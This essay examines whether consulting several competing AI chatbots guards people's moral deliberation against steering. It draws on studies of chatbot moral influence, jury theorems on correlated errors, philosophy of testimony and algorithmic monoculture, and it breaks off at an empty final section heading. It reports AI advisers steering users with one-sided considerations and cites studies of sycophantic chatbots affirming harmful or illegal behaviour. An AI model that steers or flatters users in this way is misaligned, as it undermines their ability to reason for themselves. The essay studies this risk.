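# Whether Competing AI Advisers Protect Moral Deliberation from Steering

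## What the safeguard is and what it requires

Many people now talk through moral problems with AI chatbots. A chatbot can push them towards conclusions its makers chose, or towards values it acquired by accident in training. One proposed safeguard is to consult several chatbots from competing companies instead of one.

Suppose a woman has paid for her brother's drug treatment three times, and he has relapsed each time. She asks five chatbots, from five companies, whether it would be wrong to stop paying. All five answer that it would not be wrong, so long as she stays in touch with him. She is relieved, then wonders how much to trust their agreement. It is good evidence if the five systems reached the answer separately, but if they all absorbed it from the same material, it is roughly as much evidence as one system's answer would have been.

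### Advisers, providers and steering

An adviser here is an AI system that a person consults while working out what to think or do about a moral question. The provider is the company or body that trains the adviser and offers it to people. Steering means moving a person's moral conclusions in a direction set by the adviser or its provider, by means other than good reasons the person can assess. An adviser steers the woman if it changes her mind by mentioning only the considerations on one side, even if every sentence is true, but not if it changes her mind by telling her about a free treatment place. It is sometimes unclear whether an adviser has steered someone, because people disagree about what counts as a good reason.

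Providers deliberately shape chatbots' moral answers. Scientific American's *Should religious thinkers help shape AI?*, a reader discussion from mid-2026, describes AI companies deciding how chatbots should respond to questions about grief, family, medicine, sexuality and belief. It also describes Anthropic consulting theologians and ethicists while refining its chatbot Claude. Shaping answers becomes steering only when the provider gives the user its view as a conclusion, without reasons she can weigh.

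An unintended lean is one that nobody chose, and it can enter during either stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing, and it picks up the attitudes in that writing along with the grammar and the facts. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reviews earlier research which found that language models carry human-like moral biases reflecting existing social norms. Post-training then shapes how the model answers and what views it expresses. Developers show it examples of good answers, reward the responses that human raters or other models prefer, and sometimes train it on written principles. Deliberate choices mostly enter at this stage, but accidents can too. For example, if raters happen to like reassuring answers, the model learns to give them.

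A second opinion has a fair chance of catching a provider that deliberately pushes its own agenda, because rival providers have no obvious reason to push the same one. An accidental lean is harder to catch, because companies that train on much the same text and reward much the same kind of answer may all develop it.

### How far a single adviser moves people

A safeguard is needed because chatbots influence people's judgments of right and wrong, and the evidence for this goes back to ChatGPT's first weeks. In December 2022, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several times, in slightly different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, 2023). Some answers favoured the sacrifice and some opposed it. The researchers kept three of each and showed one to each of 1,851 US residents, who then judged one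 of two versions of the trolley problem. In one version, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the other, the way to stop the trolley is to push a large stranger off a bridge.

People found the sacrifice more acceptable after reading advice for it and less acceptable after reading advice against it. In the bridge version, the advice flipped the majority verdict. Telling people that the advice came from a chatbot made almost no difference. 80% said they would have judged the same way without the advice, but the judgements they believed they would have made still followed the advice they had received. Since the advice supported opposite answers to the same question, whatever influenced people was not a reliable guide to the right answer.

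As planned in advance, Krügel and colleagues analysed only the 767 people who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. People who remember advice are probably the ones it affected most, so the effect on everyone else may be smaller. A follow-up, Ikeda's *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (2024), partly eases this concern. In two studies with 1,925 people, ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as expert advice did, although it did not change some decisions, particularly those rooted in negative emotions.

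Those trolley subjects read a fixed transcript, and nobody had planned the chatbot's inconsistency. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to deliberate steering in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*. They instructed one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to reason from moral rules (deontology) and another to reason from overall welfare (utilitarianism). In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone, judged them again a week later while discussing each with one of the bots, and judged them alone once more two weeks after that. Each bot strengthened people's inclination toward its own kind of moral reasoning and left the other inclination about the same. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.9 to 1 standard deviations on each inclination, and two weeks later they still differed by 0.5 to 0.7.

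That is a large effect for a few hours of chat. But people saw the same 20 dilemmas every time, so some of the lasting effect could be memory of particular answers rather than a changed outlook. A second experiment, with 274 Americans, gives limited evidence that outlooks did change. Talking with the rule-based bot strengthened people's deontological inclination, which in turn lowered their agreement with 10 of 11 proposed policies, on issues such as abortion and compulsory vaccination, that the bot had not been asked to promote. The welfare-based bot had no such indirect effect.

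People may not notice when a chatbot is steering their moral judgments. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a chatbot argued against each participant's starting view, towards leniency if the person had judged an act harshly and towards strictness if not. On a nine-point scale of immorality, low ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and high ones fell from 7.5 to 7.1, and both shifts were still present two weeks later. Participants liked the persuading bot about as much as a neutral one and found it no more convincing. The study was small, with 53 participants, and similar ratings for the two bots are only indirect evidence that participants didn't notice the steering.

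The best measurements of persuasive force come from politics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 18,978 conversations in which AI systems or humans tried to persuade people, mostly on UK policy questions. The AI systems moved opinion 4.6 percentage points further than elite debaters did. The debaters included four world champions who had researched the issues in advance and stood to win cash prizes. The AI systems' advantage seems to come from writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers held an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had been coached against it.

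Unlike an ordinary adviser, these systems were told to persuade, but the finding about volume is still directly relevant to moral advice. An adviser can change someone's views considerably by offering more considerations than that person can check, and if they all come from one side, the person cannot tell what is missing.

### What is at stake when everyone asks

Human advisers such as priests, aunts and newspaper columnists have always steered people, but there are many of them and they lean in different directions. A popular chatbot exposes all its users to the same leanings. Teng and colleagues cite an estimate of 900 million weekly users for ChatGPT alone. At that scale, a nudge too small for any one person to notice could still shift what a society thinks.

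Well before chatbots were good at giving moral advice, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) proposed an AI moral adviser in *The Artificial Moral Advisor*. They modelled it on the "ideal observer", Roderick Firth's imagined judge who is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent. Unlike Firth's observer, which has a single standpoint for everyone, the adviser would start from the user's own principles and values, so Giubilini and Savulescu argued that it would enhance people's moral autonomy. Their argument depends on the system adding nothing of its own. But the chatbots people consult are general-purpose products, and in the trolley experiment people adopted a chatbot's more or less random stance as their own.

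The stakes look larger to those who think humanity has much moral thinking left to do. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have argued that once the risk of human extinction is very low, people should work out what is worth pursuing before they do anything irreversible with the future. They call this the long reflection. Ord's book *The Precipice*, in a passage quoted at the start of the essay *For A Deep Reflection*, describes it as a time to consider "what we truly desire". MacAskill suggested in 2018 that it might occupy ten billion people for 10,000 years. The economist Robin Hanson calls the plan a "crazy bad idea" in an essay listed in the EA Forum's entry *Long reflection*.

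Torges (2026), in *How long is the long reflection?*, has the impression that people in the field now take seriously a shorter reflection, lasting weeks or months, with AI doing much of the work. Torges doubts it can be that quick. In Torges's view, AI can help people learn facts faster, but they have to live through a change in their values, and an AI system can at most be something like a mentor or a friend in that process. People would then have to learn to tell whether its influence serves or undermines them, which is again the problem of steering.

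MacAskill's more recent ideal, "viatopia", is a society in which "many different moral points of view can flourish" (quoted in *Why viatopia is important*). If all the popular advisers leaned the same way, they would work against this ideal. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) goes further, arguing for giving most high-stakes decisions to well-tested AI systems that revise their own values through moral argument. A lean in those systems could then affect decisions without first influencing a person's thinking.

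### Three ways several advisers could help

The everyday form of the safeguard was suggested almost as soon as there was evidence of the problem. When the University of Southern Denmark (2023) publicised the trolley study, co-author Andreas Ostermaier suggested that users ask ChatGPT for the cons if it has given the pros, "double-check with another bot", and maybe talk to other people. Another bot could help in three ways, which are easy to confuse.

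Consulting several advisers could average out their errors. Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them right, and each of five advisers picks the right one 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 84% of the time, and when all five agree, their answer will be right almost 99% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, both figures are 70%. Real advisers fall somewhere between, depending on how closely their errors are linked, and the woman with the brother cannot tell that from the five answers. All of this assumes that the question has a right answer, which some people would dispute in her case.

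Disagreement could also expose a steered adviser. This doesn't require a reliable majority, because one adviser that doesn't lean the same way is enough to show the user that something needs explaining. It would have helped in the trolley experiment, where each person read one confident answer and nobody saw that ChatGPT had also given the opposite one. But disagreement does not reveal which adviser is steered, and it can occur when neither is. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of four models that kept the moral conflict fixed but varied how the story was told and how the verdict was requested. Changing the point of view often flipped the verdict, and changing how the verdict was requested flipped it even more often. Two advisers may therefore differ only because the user phrased the question differently the second time.

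Finally, several advisers could widen the range of considerations a person meets. If four advisers talk about the woman's right to protect her savings and the fifth asks what she promised her mother, she has gained another consideration, even if she ends up agreeing with the four. This benefit depends little on the advisers' verdicts and does not require the question to have a correct answer. It is also better suited than a vote to the slow change of values that Torges describes.

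### What has to be true for it to work

The safeguard works only if advisers differ, their differences cover the outlooks relevant to the question, people consult more than one adviser, and people use the disagreement well. The evidence, from theorems to market surveys, has to be judged against these conditions.

Competing advisers may not differ much. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* (2026) describes a blind test in which people preferred ChatGPT's advice 59.6% of the time over that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". Appiah attributed this to the AI's persuasiveness and to a "cultural average" it had found in its broad training. This is one philosopher's guess, but if he is right, other companies' models may well have found the same average. Asking five of them could then leave a person worse off than asking one, because she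 would come away with the same leaning and more confidence in it.

Differences between advisers can also be real but irrelevant. Five advisers might argue about whether the woman should set her brother a deadline, while none of them takes seriously the view that duties to family still hold when they become burdensome. She would hear plenty of disagreement but never an outlook that a large part of the world holds. Which outlooks are relevant is itself a moral question, so no measure of variety can settle it completely.

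The other two conditions concern the people asking. A choice of advisers does not protect people who use only one. Competition between providers might still improve that adviser, but that is a separate argument that needs its own evidence. People who consult several advisers may also do it badly. Wits University's *Advisor, confidant and friend (without benefits)* (2026) cites studies suggesting that people mostly prefer agreeable, even sycophantic chatbots for advice about their relationships, including when the chatbot affirms harmful or illegal behaviour. Someone with that preference can keep asking different advisers until one tells her what she wants to hear.

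## How much several advisers add when their mistakes are linked

The woman whose five chatbots all approved of stopping the payments to her brother wants to know how much weight to give their agreement. The oldest mathematical answer is a theorem about majority voting that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published in 1785. The theorem is encouraging, but it assumes a kind of independence that chatbots probably lack.

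### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Condorcet assumed that every voter has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that one voter's being right makes it no more or less likely that another is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern statement of his result: as an odd-numbered group grows, the probability that its majority is right rises towards certainty. Similarly, the more times a coin weighted towards heads is tossed, the more likely it is that most tosses land heads.

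If three advisers are each independently right 70% of the time, the majority is right in 78.4% of cases (all three are right in 34.3% and exactly two in 44.1%). With five advisers the figure is 83.7%, and with 101 the majority is wrong less than once in 10,000 questions. If each adviser is right only 40% of the time, adding advisers makes the majority less accurate, and a majority of five is right in 32% of cases.

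Moral questions often have more than two possible answers. The woman could stop paying, pay again, or pay on a condition. Christian List and Robert Goodin showed in 2001 that the most popular answer still becomes reliable in a large group if each voter is more likely to choose the right option than any particular wrong one, even when the chance of choosing the right one is well below half.

When advisers are not equally competent, following the majority can be worse than following the best one. If one adviser is right 90% of the time and two others are each right 60% of the time, a majority of the three is right only 79% of the time. The woman would do better to listen to the best adviser alone, if she could tell which one it was.

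### Five advisers that sometimes act as one

Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. A secret ballot stops voters from influencing one another, but their votes can still be correlated because they have seen the same evidence or learned the same concepts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts this with doctors who each run a separate test on a patient, so that every extra doctor adds new information. Chatbots trained on much the same writing seem more like doctors who all read the same file, each adding only another interpretation, though how closely the chatbots' errors are linked has to be measured.

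In a simple model of linked mistakes, five advisers all give the same shared answer with probability c, and that answer is right 70% of the time. Otherwise they answer independently, each still right 70% of the time, and the majority is right in 83.7% of cases. If c is 0.6, the majority is right in 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 83.7% of cases overall, or about 75.5%. The four extra advisers therefore add about 5.5 percentage points to the accuracy of a single adviser, compared with almost 14 if all five were always independent.

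Unanimity loses even more of its value. In the copying model, all five advisers agree on two questions out of three. Their shared answer is right only 73% of the time, barely more often than a single adviser's, whereas it would be right almost 99% of the time if they were independent. A four-to-one split is better evidence in this model, with the majority right 93% of the time, because advisers who were copying would all agree. Real advisers overlap in messier ways, so a dissenting adviser is not a reliable sign that the majority is right.

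A standard formula expresses the loss as an effective number of advisers, meaning the number of independent advisers that would be worth as much as the correlated ones she consulted. Suppose each adviser gives a numerical estimate whose random error has variance σ². The average of n independent estimates has error variance σ²/n. If every pair of errors has correlation r, the variance is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n instead. Setting this equal to the variance for m independent advisers, σ²/m, and solving for m gives

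effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

In the copying model, r equals c. Five advisers at r = 0.6 are therefore worth 5/3.4, or about 1.5 independent ones, and ten are worth about 1.6. The effective number never exceeds 1/r, which is 1.67 here, however many advisers she consults.

The formula measures the precision of an average, so it is only a rough guide to votes. In the copying model, the majority of an unlimited number of advisers would be right 82% of the time. That is more often than a majority of three independent advisers, even though the effective number is below two.

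### The chance that every adviser steers

The same model applies to exposure, where the woman needs only one adviser that doesn't steer her. If each adviser steers on 20% of questions, independently of the others, all five steer on the same question once in 3,125 questions. If instead they share a common draw with probability 0.6, all five steer on about 12% of questions (0.6 × 20%, plus a tiny remainder).

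| Advisers consulted | Majority right, independent | Majority right, c = 0.6 | All steer, independent | All steer, c = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 73.4% | 0.8% | 12.3% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 75.5% | 0.03% | 12.0% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 82% | 0% | 12% |

Cutting the risk from 20% to 12% is still worthwhile, and a second adviser alone cuts it to 13.6%. Further advisers of the same kind hardly help. An adviser whose steering has different causes would help much more, even if it were less accurate than the others.

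The failures in that 12% are also the worst kind, because the advisers that share a draw all steer her the same way and she sees no disagreement. If independent advisers all happened to steer her, they might still contradict one another.

### Questions that mislead every adviser

The copying model treats every question as equally hard, but some questions come with misleading evidence or a popular bad argument, and most advisers may get those wrong together. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann allowed for this in a 2013 jury theorem, in which an adviser's chance of being right varies with the circumstances. They required only that this chance be above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by that amount. Larger groups still do better under this theorem, but instead of approaching certainty, their accuracy approaches the probability that the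 circumstances put an adviser's chance of being right above one half, plus half the probability that they put it at exactly one half.

For example, suppose each adviser is right 80% of the time on five questions out of six and 20% of the time on the sixth, which is misleading. The average is still 70%. A majority of five is now right 79.5% of the time, and adding more advisers can't raise that above five in six, or 83.3%. On the misleading questions, the majority of five is right less than 6% of the time, compared with 20% for a single adviser.

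Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem addresses a problem with earlier attempts to repair Condorcet's. Votes become independent when everything that influences more than one voter is held fixed. But some combinations of those influences will inevitably mislead voters, who are then no longer more likely to be right than wrong. So when independence is secured this way, the assumption that voters are competent usually fails.

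According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ladha modelled the links between voters directly in 1992, using pairwise correlations, and in 1995 obtained a result in which more independence produces better majority decisions. But pairwise correlations don't fully determine how accurate a group can be. In the example with misleading questions, any two advisers' correctness has a correlation of about 0.24, and the group's accuracy has a ceiling of 83%. A copying model with the same correlation has a ceiling of 93%. Two groups of chatbots could therefore look equally similar in pairwise tests and still differ a good deal in how accurate they could be as a group.

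### Why averaging leaves a shared bias in place

A shared bias pushes advisers in the same direction every time, whereas correlated errors can be too harsh on one question and too lenient on the next. Suppose advisers rate how wrong an act is from 0 to 10, and the right rating for stopping the payments is 2. Every adviser leans one point towards severity and also makes an independent error with a standard deviation of two points. As the woman consults more advisers, their independent errors cancel out and the average approaches 3 instead of the correct 2.

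The expected squared error of the average is b² + σ²/n, where b is the shared bias. Only the second term shrinks as n grows. In the example, the expected squared error is 5 for one adviser, 1.8 for five and 1.04 for a hundred. The effective number doesn't reflect the shared bias, because the errors around that bias are independent and five advisers still count as five. A careful user who calculated a margin of error would become more confident in the wrong rating as n grew.

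A jury theorem for averages requires the estimates to be correct in expectation, a condition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as both essential and "suspicious". Taking the median, or middle answer, can be safer than taking the average. Michael Morreau proved in 2021 that when independent voters choose among ordered grades, such as "fine", "wrong" and "very wrong", the median grade becomes reliable if the voters' bias is small enough. In practice, this requires that fewer than half of the answers err on the same side. If 45% of answers are too severe, 15% too lenient and 40% right, the median of a large group is right. If 55% are too severe, the median is wrong, and adding advisers makes that error more likely.

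Averaging cancels biases that point in opposite directions. If three advisers lean one point towards severity and two lean one point towards leniency, the average leans only a fifth of a point towards severity. The case for consulting competitors is therefore strongest when their outlooks oppose each other.

### Whether dependent agreement is evidence

Philosophers of testimony have debated the same problem about experts and their listeners. In *Experts* (2001), Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Someone who has heard the guru's view learns nothing more when followers agree with it, however many there are.

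Goldman defended this with Bayes' rule, which measures evidence by how much more likely it is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an adviser gives the right answer 70% of the time, whether that answer is "yes" or "no". Its "yes" multiplies the odds that "yes" is right by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33, which raises the probability from 50% to 70%. A second, independent "yes" multiplies the odds by another 2.33 and raises the probability to 84%. A blind follower's "yes" leaves the odds unchanged. In the copying model with c = 0.6, the second "yes" multiplies the odds by about 1.22, and the probability reaches only 74%.

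The second adviser's agreement can be worthless even if it doesn't copy the first every time. For Goldman, the agreement has value only if the second adviser is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. That could be the case if the second adviser has its own access to the facts, or if it examines the first adviser's reasons and would reject bad ones.

In *When experts disagree*, Coady (2007) replied that Goldman's principle is not true in general and gave a qualified defence of counting heads. Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* that, for Coady, followers may be good judges of whom to follow. If sensible people trust a weather forecaster because they know the forecaster's record, their agreement is a reason to trust the forecast, even though none of them can forecast the weather.

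*Belief Dependence* (Barnett, 2019) describes a distinction Jennifer Lackey drew in 2013 between autonomous followers, who check that a source is reliable and watch for signs of error, and followers who merely repeat it. Lackey argued that an autonomous follower's agreement adds support. Agreement from a follower who merely repeats the source adds none, but she attributed this to that follower's irrationality and so saw no need for a special principle about dependence.

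Barnett answered with a case in which nobody copies anyone. Millions of people judge the sex of a chick by the way it struts, a method that is right 90% of the time and that they never misapply. They all say the chick is male. One person uses a different, equally reliable method and says it is female. The millions are rational, and each may have discovered the method alone, yet their agreement is no stronger evidence than one person's opinion. Barnett explains that agreement adds nothing when someone who knew the set-up and the opinions already given could have been certain of it in advance.

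This case fits chatbots better than the guru does, because chatbots from different companies can reach the same answer in the same way without consulting each other. Coady's and Lackey's point still applies to some extent. If one provider had carefully tested a rival's moral judgement before training its own adviser on the rival's answers, that choice would be some evidence in the rival's favour. But the evidence would come from the provider's test, and a user could take that into account without asking the second adviser anything. Barnett makes the same reply about a student who vets a classmate before copying her exam answer.

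Predictable agreement doesn't always show dependence, though. Two advisers that are each right five times out of six must agree on at least two thirds of questions, because they are both usually right. Barnett therefore defines two advisers as fully independent if, once we know the right answer, learning what one said doesn't change the probability of what the other will say.

Measuring a correlation doesn't reveal its source. Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) point out in *The problem of dependency* that shared evidence, conferring and shared training can all produce the same pattern of agreement, but each calls for discounting that agreement by a different amount. They also describe cases in which dependence helps. If someone doesn't know whether a measuring device works at all, several matching readings from it suggest that it isn't producing noise, which can be more informative than a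 reading from a second device. A chatbot that answers consistently isn't answering at random, but its answers could still all be biased in the same direction.

Independence doesn't guarantee accuracy. *The Value of Independence between Experts* (Wright, 2024) examines Finnur Dellsén's proof that agreement among more autonomous experts is more reliable. The proof assumes that a dependent group and an independent one are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is true. Since dependent experts agree more often overall, all their extra agreement must be on false claims. If the two groups are instead equally likely to agree on false claims, the dependent group's agreement is more reliable. Wright concludes that independence is valuable when it brings more varied criticism to bear on a claim, which makes it more likely that someone can spot a mistake. On that view, the woman should care less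 about how many advisers say yes than about whether any of them has seriously tried to argue for no.

### Whether moral questions have right answers to converge on

All the accuracy figures depend on each question having an objectively correct answer. In *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann call this the theorems' main metaphysical assumption. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether moral questions have such answers.

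Someone who believes in moral truths can apply the theorems, but nobody can check whether an adviser is right about 70% of moral questions, or even half, without first deciding the answers. If the usual view of family duty is mistaken and the advisers have absorbed it, each may be right less than half the time on questions about it, in which case a larger majority is more likely to be wrong.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard for a right answer can be one that people have constructed, as long as it is in place before the vote, so belief in moral truths independent of human minds isn't required. If the woman wants to know what her own settled values imply about her brother, her advisers can get that right or wrong. But if she is still working out what she values, partly through these conversations, the standard changes with the advice. Steering could then give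 her the values by which she later judges the advice to have been good, and counting the advisers' votes would not protect her from that.

Much of a moral problem is factual, even for someone who denies that moral questions have right answers. Suppose a woman asks three advisers whether to pay for another treatment for her brother. All three agree that she should pay only if it would probably help and she owes him that help. The first thinks both conditions are met. The second thinks the treatment would help but that she doesn't owe it, and the third thinks she owes it but that it wouldn't help. They advise against paying by two to one, although a majority accepts each reason for paying. If she asks about the reasons separately, she can count opinions on whether the treatment would help, which advisers can be right or wrong about, and decide for herself what she owes him.

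The calculations about exposure also still hold, because they depend on how often advisers steer, not on how often they are right. She needs some standard for telling a good reason from a manipulative one, but it can be her own. She can also still collect considerations, but if all five advisers draw on the same writing, the fifth list may mostly repeat the first.

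## Whether it is harmful for everyone to rely on one algorithm

If everyone asks the same adviser about problems like the woman's, the advice she gets may be no worse, and may even be better if people have settled on the best adviser available. But when that adviser is wrong, everyone gets the wrong advice. Computer scientists call it algorithmic monoculture when many decisions or opinions depend on the same algorithm, or on algorithms that behave alike. The name comes from farming, where a region that plants a single crop can lose its whole harvest to one disease. Most of the theory is about hiring, and not all of it applies to moral advice.

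### Two firms and one ranking

The usual worry was that a shared algorithm would work well until conditions changed and then fail everywhere at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, asked whether one could also do harm in ordinary conditions. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a more accurate algorithm available to both. The firms hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked applicant still available. If both use the algorithm, they work from the same ranking and share its mistakes.

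A stripped-down example shows how this can hurt them. Suppose one applicant is outstanding and the firms care only about hiring her. Each firm's own recruiters put her top of their list half the time and otherwise overlook her completely. The algorithm puts her top 70% of the time. All these mistakes are independent of one another. A firm's chance of hiring her is then:

| | Other firm uses the algorithm | Other firm uses its recruiters |
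|---|---|---|
| Firm uses the algorithm | 35% | 52.5% |
| Firm uses its recruiters | 32.5% | 37.5% |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does, so both adopt it. Each then has a 35% chance of hiring the candidate, compared with 37.5% if both had kept using their recruiters. The chance is lower because two independent searches find her 75% of the time, while the algorithm's single search finds her only 70% of the time.

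Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that the same thing can happen with full rankings, under two conditions. The first is that when two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list is better on average than the second candidate on that list. A committee filling two posts would then do better to hire its first choice and rank the remaining applicants afresh than to hire the top two from one ranking. The second condition is that a firm hiring second with its own recruiters does better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because the rival is more likely to have left a good candidate. If both conditions hold, then however accurate the recruiters are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt, even though they would make better hires on average if both used their own recruiters.

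The calculated losses are small. In an example with three applicants, sharing the algorithm lowers the value of the firms' hires by about 4%, and in one with three firms, the average hire is worth 0.551 instead of 0.552. An algorithm that is far better than the recruiters does no harm (in the example above, anything over 75% is enough). The result also depends on what the errors look like. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference, and under another, with 15 applicants, the firm hiring second is better off with its rival's list than with an equally accurate list of its own.

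With many firms the gap can be much wider. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market in which an applicant gets a job if at least one firm's estimate of her clears a common bar. As the number of independent firms grows, the strongest applicants almost always clear the bar and the others almost never do, even if each firm's judgement is poor. This holds only if very large errors are rare. However, applicants are better off on average under monoculture, because anyone who gets one offer gets an offer from every firm and can take her favourite.

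Peng and Garg compared a world where every firm must share an algorithm with a world where none does. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that when firms can choose, the best possible arrangement is worth at most twice what they achieve when each acts in its own interest. (Robert Kleinberg is a different person from Jon Kleinberg of the two-firm model.) The proof assumes that for any two applicants, a source of advice is at least as likely to put them in the right order as in the wrong one. If bias can make the right order only half as likely as the wrong one, the limit rises from two to five. With no restriction on the bias, the loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

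### The same person rejected everywhere

Those results are mostly about firms. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) looked at the applicants. They define outcome homogenization as the extent to which the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom all the systems fail by the share expected if the failures were independent. Suppose three employers' systems each wrongly reject 20% of applicants. If their mistakes were independent, 0.8% of applicants would be wrongly rejected by all three. If the real figure is 4%, the score is 5.

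Researchers proposed the component-sharing hypothesis, which holds that systems built from the same parts, such as training data or an underlying model, will tend to fail the same people. To test the effect of sharing training data, they trained simple classifiers on German credit records and US census records. Some sets of classifiers learned from the same sample of people, and others from separate samples of the same population. Classifiers that shared a sample generally failed the same individuals more often, though not in every comparison. Error rates were nearly identical in both cases, so checking each system's accuracy would have missed the problem. In the census data, comparing racial groups would have mostly missed it too, because the failures were concentrated on particular people.

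Sharing a model gave less consistent results. With text, the systems that altered a shared model least were the most homogeneous, as the hypothesis predicts. With photographs of celebrities, systems built from scratch were more homogeneous than systems built on a shared model, the opposite of what it predicts. Bommasani and colleagues suspect that the systems built from scratch all picked up the quirks of that collection of photographs because they had seen nothing else. If so, knowing that two systems share a part isn't enough to tell whether they will fail together. The systems were also small classifiers, so the results are weak evidence about today's chatbots.

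In *Monoculture Robust Learning*, Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026) argue that whether extra models help depends on the source of the mistake. Some mistakes come from chance in the training process, and training again on the same data may well produce a model that gets the case right. Others arise because the data contain nobody like the person in question, so every model trained on those data is likely to fail her. More independent data would help in such cases, but Cohen and colleagues warn that running several models trained on the same data gives "false security".

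Being turned down by one employer is an ordinary disappointment, but Bommasani and colleagues see serious harm in being turned down by all of them. They draw on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who holds that a just society is one whose members can deal with each other as equals, which someone shut out of all work cannot do.

### Why the exclusion objection may fail

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, think the critics have overstated their case. Raghavan also co-wrote the two-firm result, so he is partly revisiting his own work. The most common objection is that anyone a shared algorithm ranks low will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that firms can't all hire the same person. Once the first firm has hired its top-ranked applicant, the runner-up is top of the list for the next firm. If there are 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people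 go without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm.

A shared algorithm might still shut out a whole group, such as one race, and it seems far more likely that one algorithm is biased against a group than that all 90 are. But an applicant can also end up without a job when there are 90 separate algorithms, even if none ranks her last. She could be second on every list and lose to a different person each time. If nothing is known about the algorithms, so that their rankings may as well be random, any given group is equally likely to lose out under either system. A shared algorithm is worse if every algorithm is known to put some group last, but safer if none has such an extreme bias, because separate algorithms can still exclude a group by accident.

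Hedden and Raghavan answer the objection that monoculture is unfair because it fixes each applicant's chance at zero or one, while a mixture of algorithms would give most people some chance. They reply that a shared algorithm can include randomness and that applicants don't all have an equal claim to a job. Even if fairness required chances in proportion to merit, say 90% for one person and 10% for another, always choosing the stronger applicant would be closer to that than tossing a coin.

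They also do not accept that monoculture must leave the same people jobless year after year, because a decent algorithm responds to new qualifications and recent work. Separate algorithms can also leave the same person jobless repeatedly, even when every ranking is reversed. Suppose two firms each hire one person, and one ranks three applicants A, B, C while the other ranks them C, B, A. B does not get a job, and still does not if both firms reverse their rankings the next year.

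These arguments work well for hiring, but nearly all of them depend on the number of jobs being fixed, as Hedden and Raghavan say. If every firm hired anyone who scored above a set mark, more people would get jobs under separate algorithms than under a shared one. Hedden and Raghavan dismiss this case only because it assumes extra jobs.

### Agency, and the objections that keep some force

People also object that monoculture leaves applicants with too little control over their prospects. Someone rejected by one firm can't improve her application and do better at the next if both firms use the same fixed score. Hedden and Raghavan think this describes a crude monoculture, since a shared algorithm could reward effort and education. Some of the control that separate algorithms offer is also unattractive, because it goes to people who can afford to send out many applications.

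The opposite complaint is that a single algorithm gives applicants too much control, because everyone learns to game it. But when firms use separate algorithms, applicants may benefit from gaming one firm's system instead of becoming better applicants. The paper's college example shows why there is no general answer. Suppose half of all colleges accept only the SAT, an American admissions test, and the other half accept only its rival, the ACT. If every college starts accepting both, a student who has time to prepare for only one test can apply anywhere, but one who would have prepared for both loses the advantage of competing in two separate pools.

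Hedden and Raghavan take the objections about information more seriously. Separate algorithms use more evidence than one algorithm of the same quality, as the two-firm example shows. But real algorithms make correlated mistakes, which shrinks the advantage, and a firm that finds good applicants whom its rivals overlook has a reason to depart from the shared list. One could also combine the separate algorithms into one "ensemble", for instance by averaging their scores. In simulations with 1,000 applicants, firms sharing an ensemble hired slightly better people than firms with separate algorithms, and both did better than firms sharing an ordinary algorithm.

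The objection to monoculture that Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps most compelling is that it stops people from trying things. For example, people might choose between two slot machines, one of which pays out more often, by playing whichever has the better record so far. If they all share one record and the better machine has an unlucky start, everyone abandons it, and nobody gathers the evidence that would correct the mistake. But if they form separate groups with separate records, some group will probably stay with the better machine. Hedden and Raghavan proved that, given enough time, separate groups identify the better machine more often than players who share one record.

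They add that real platforms do experiment, and that people with varied tastes explore without meaning to. In a simulation of hiring, an ensemble again made better choices than separate algorithms and learned about as much. But they admit that building an ensemble may not be practical, because somebody would first have to collect all the separate judgements, which may defeat the purpose of having an algorithm.

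### What changes when the algorithm gives moral advice

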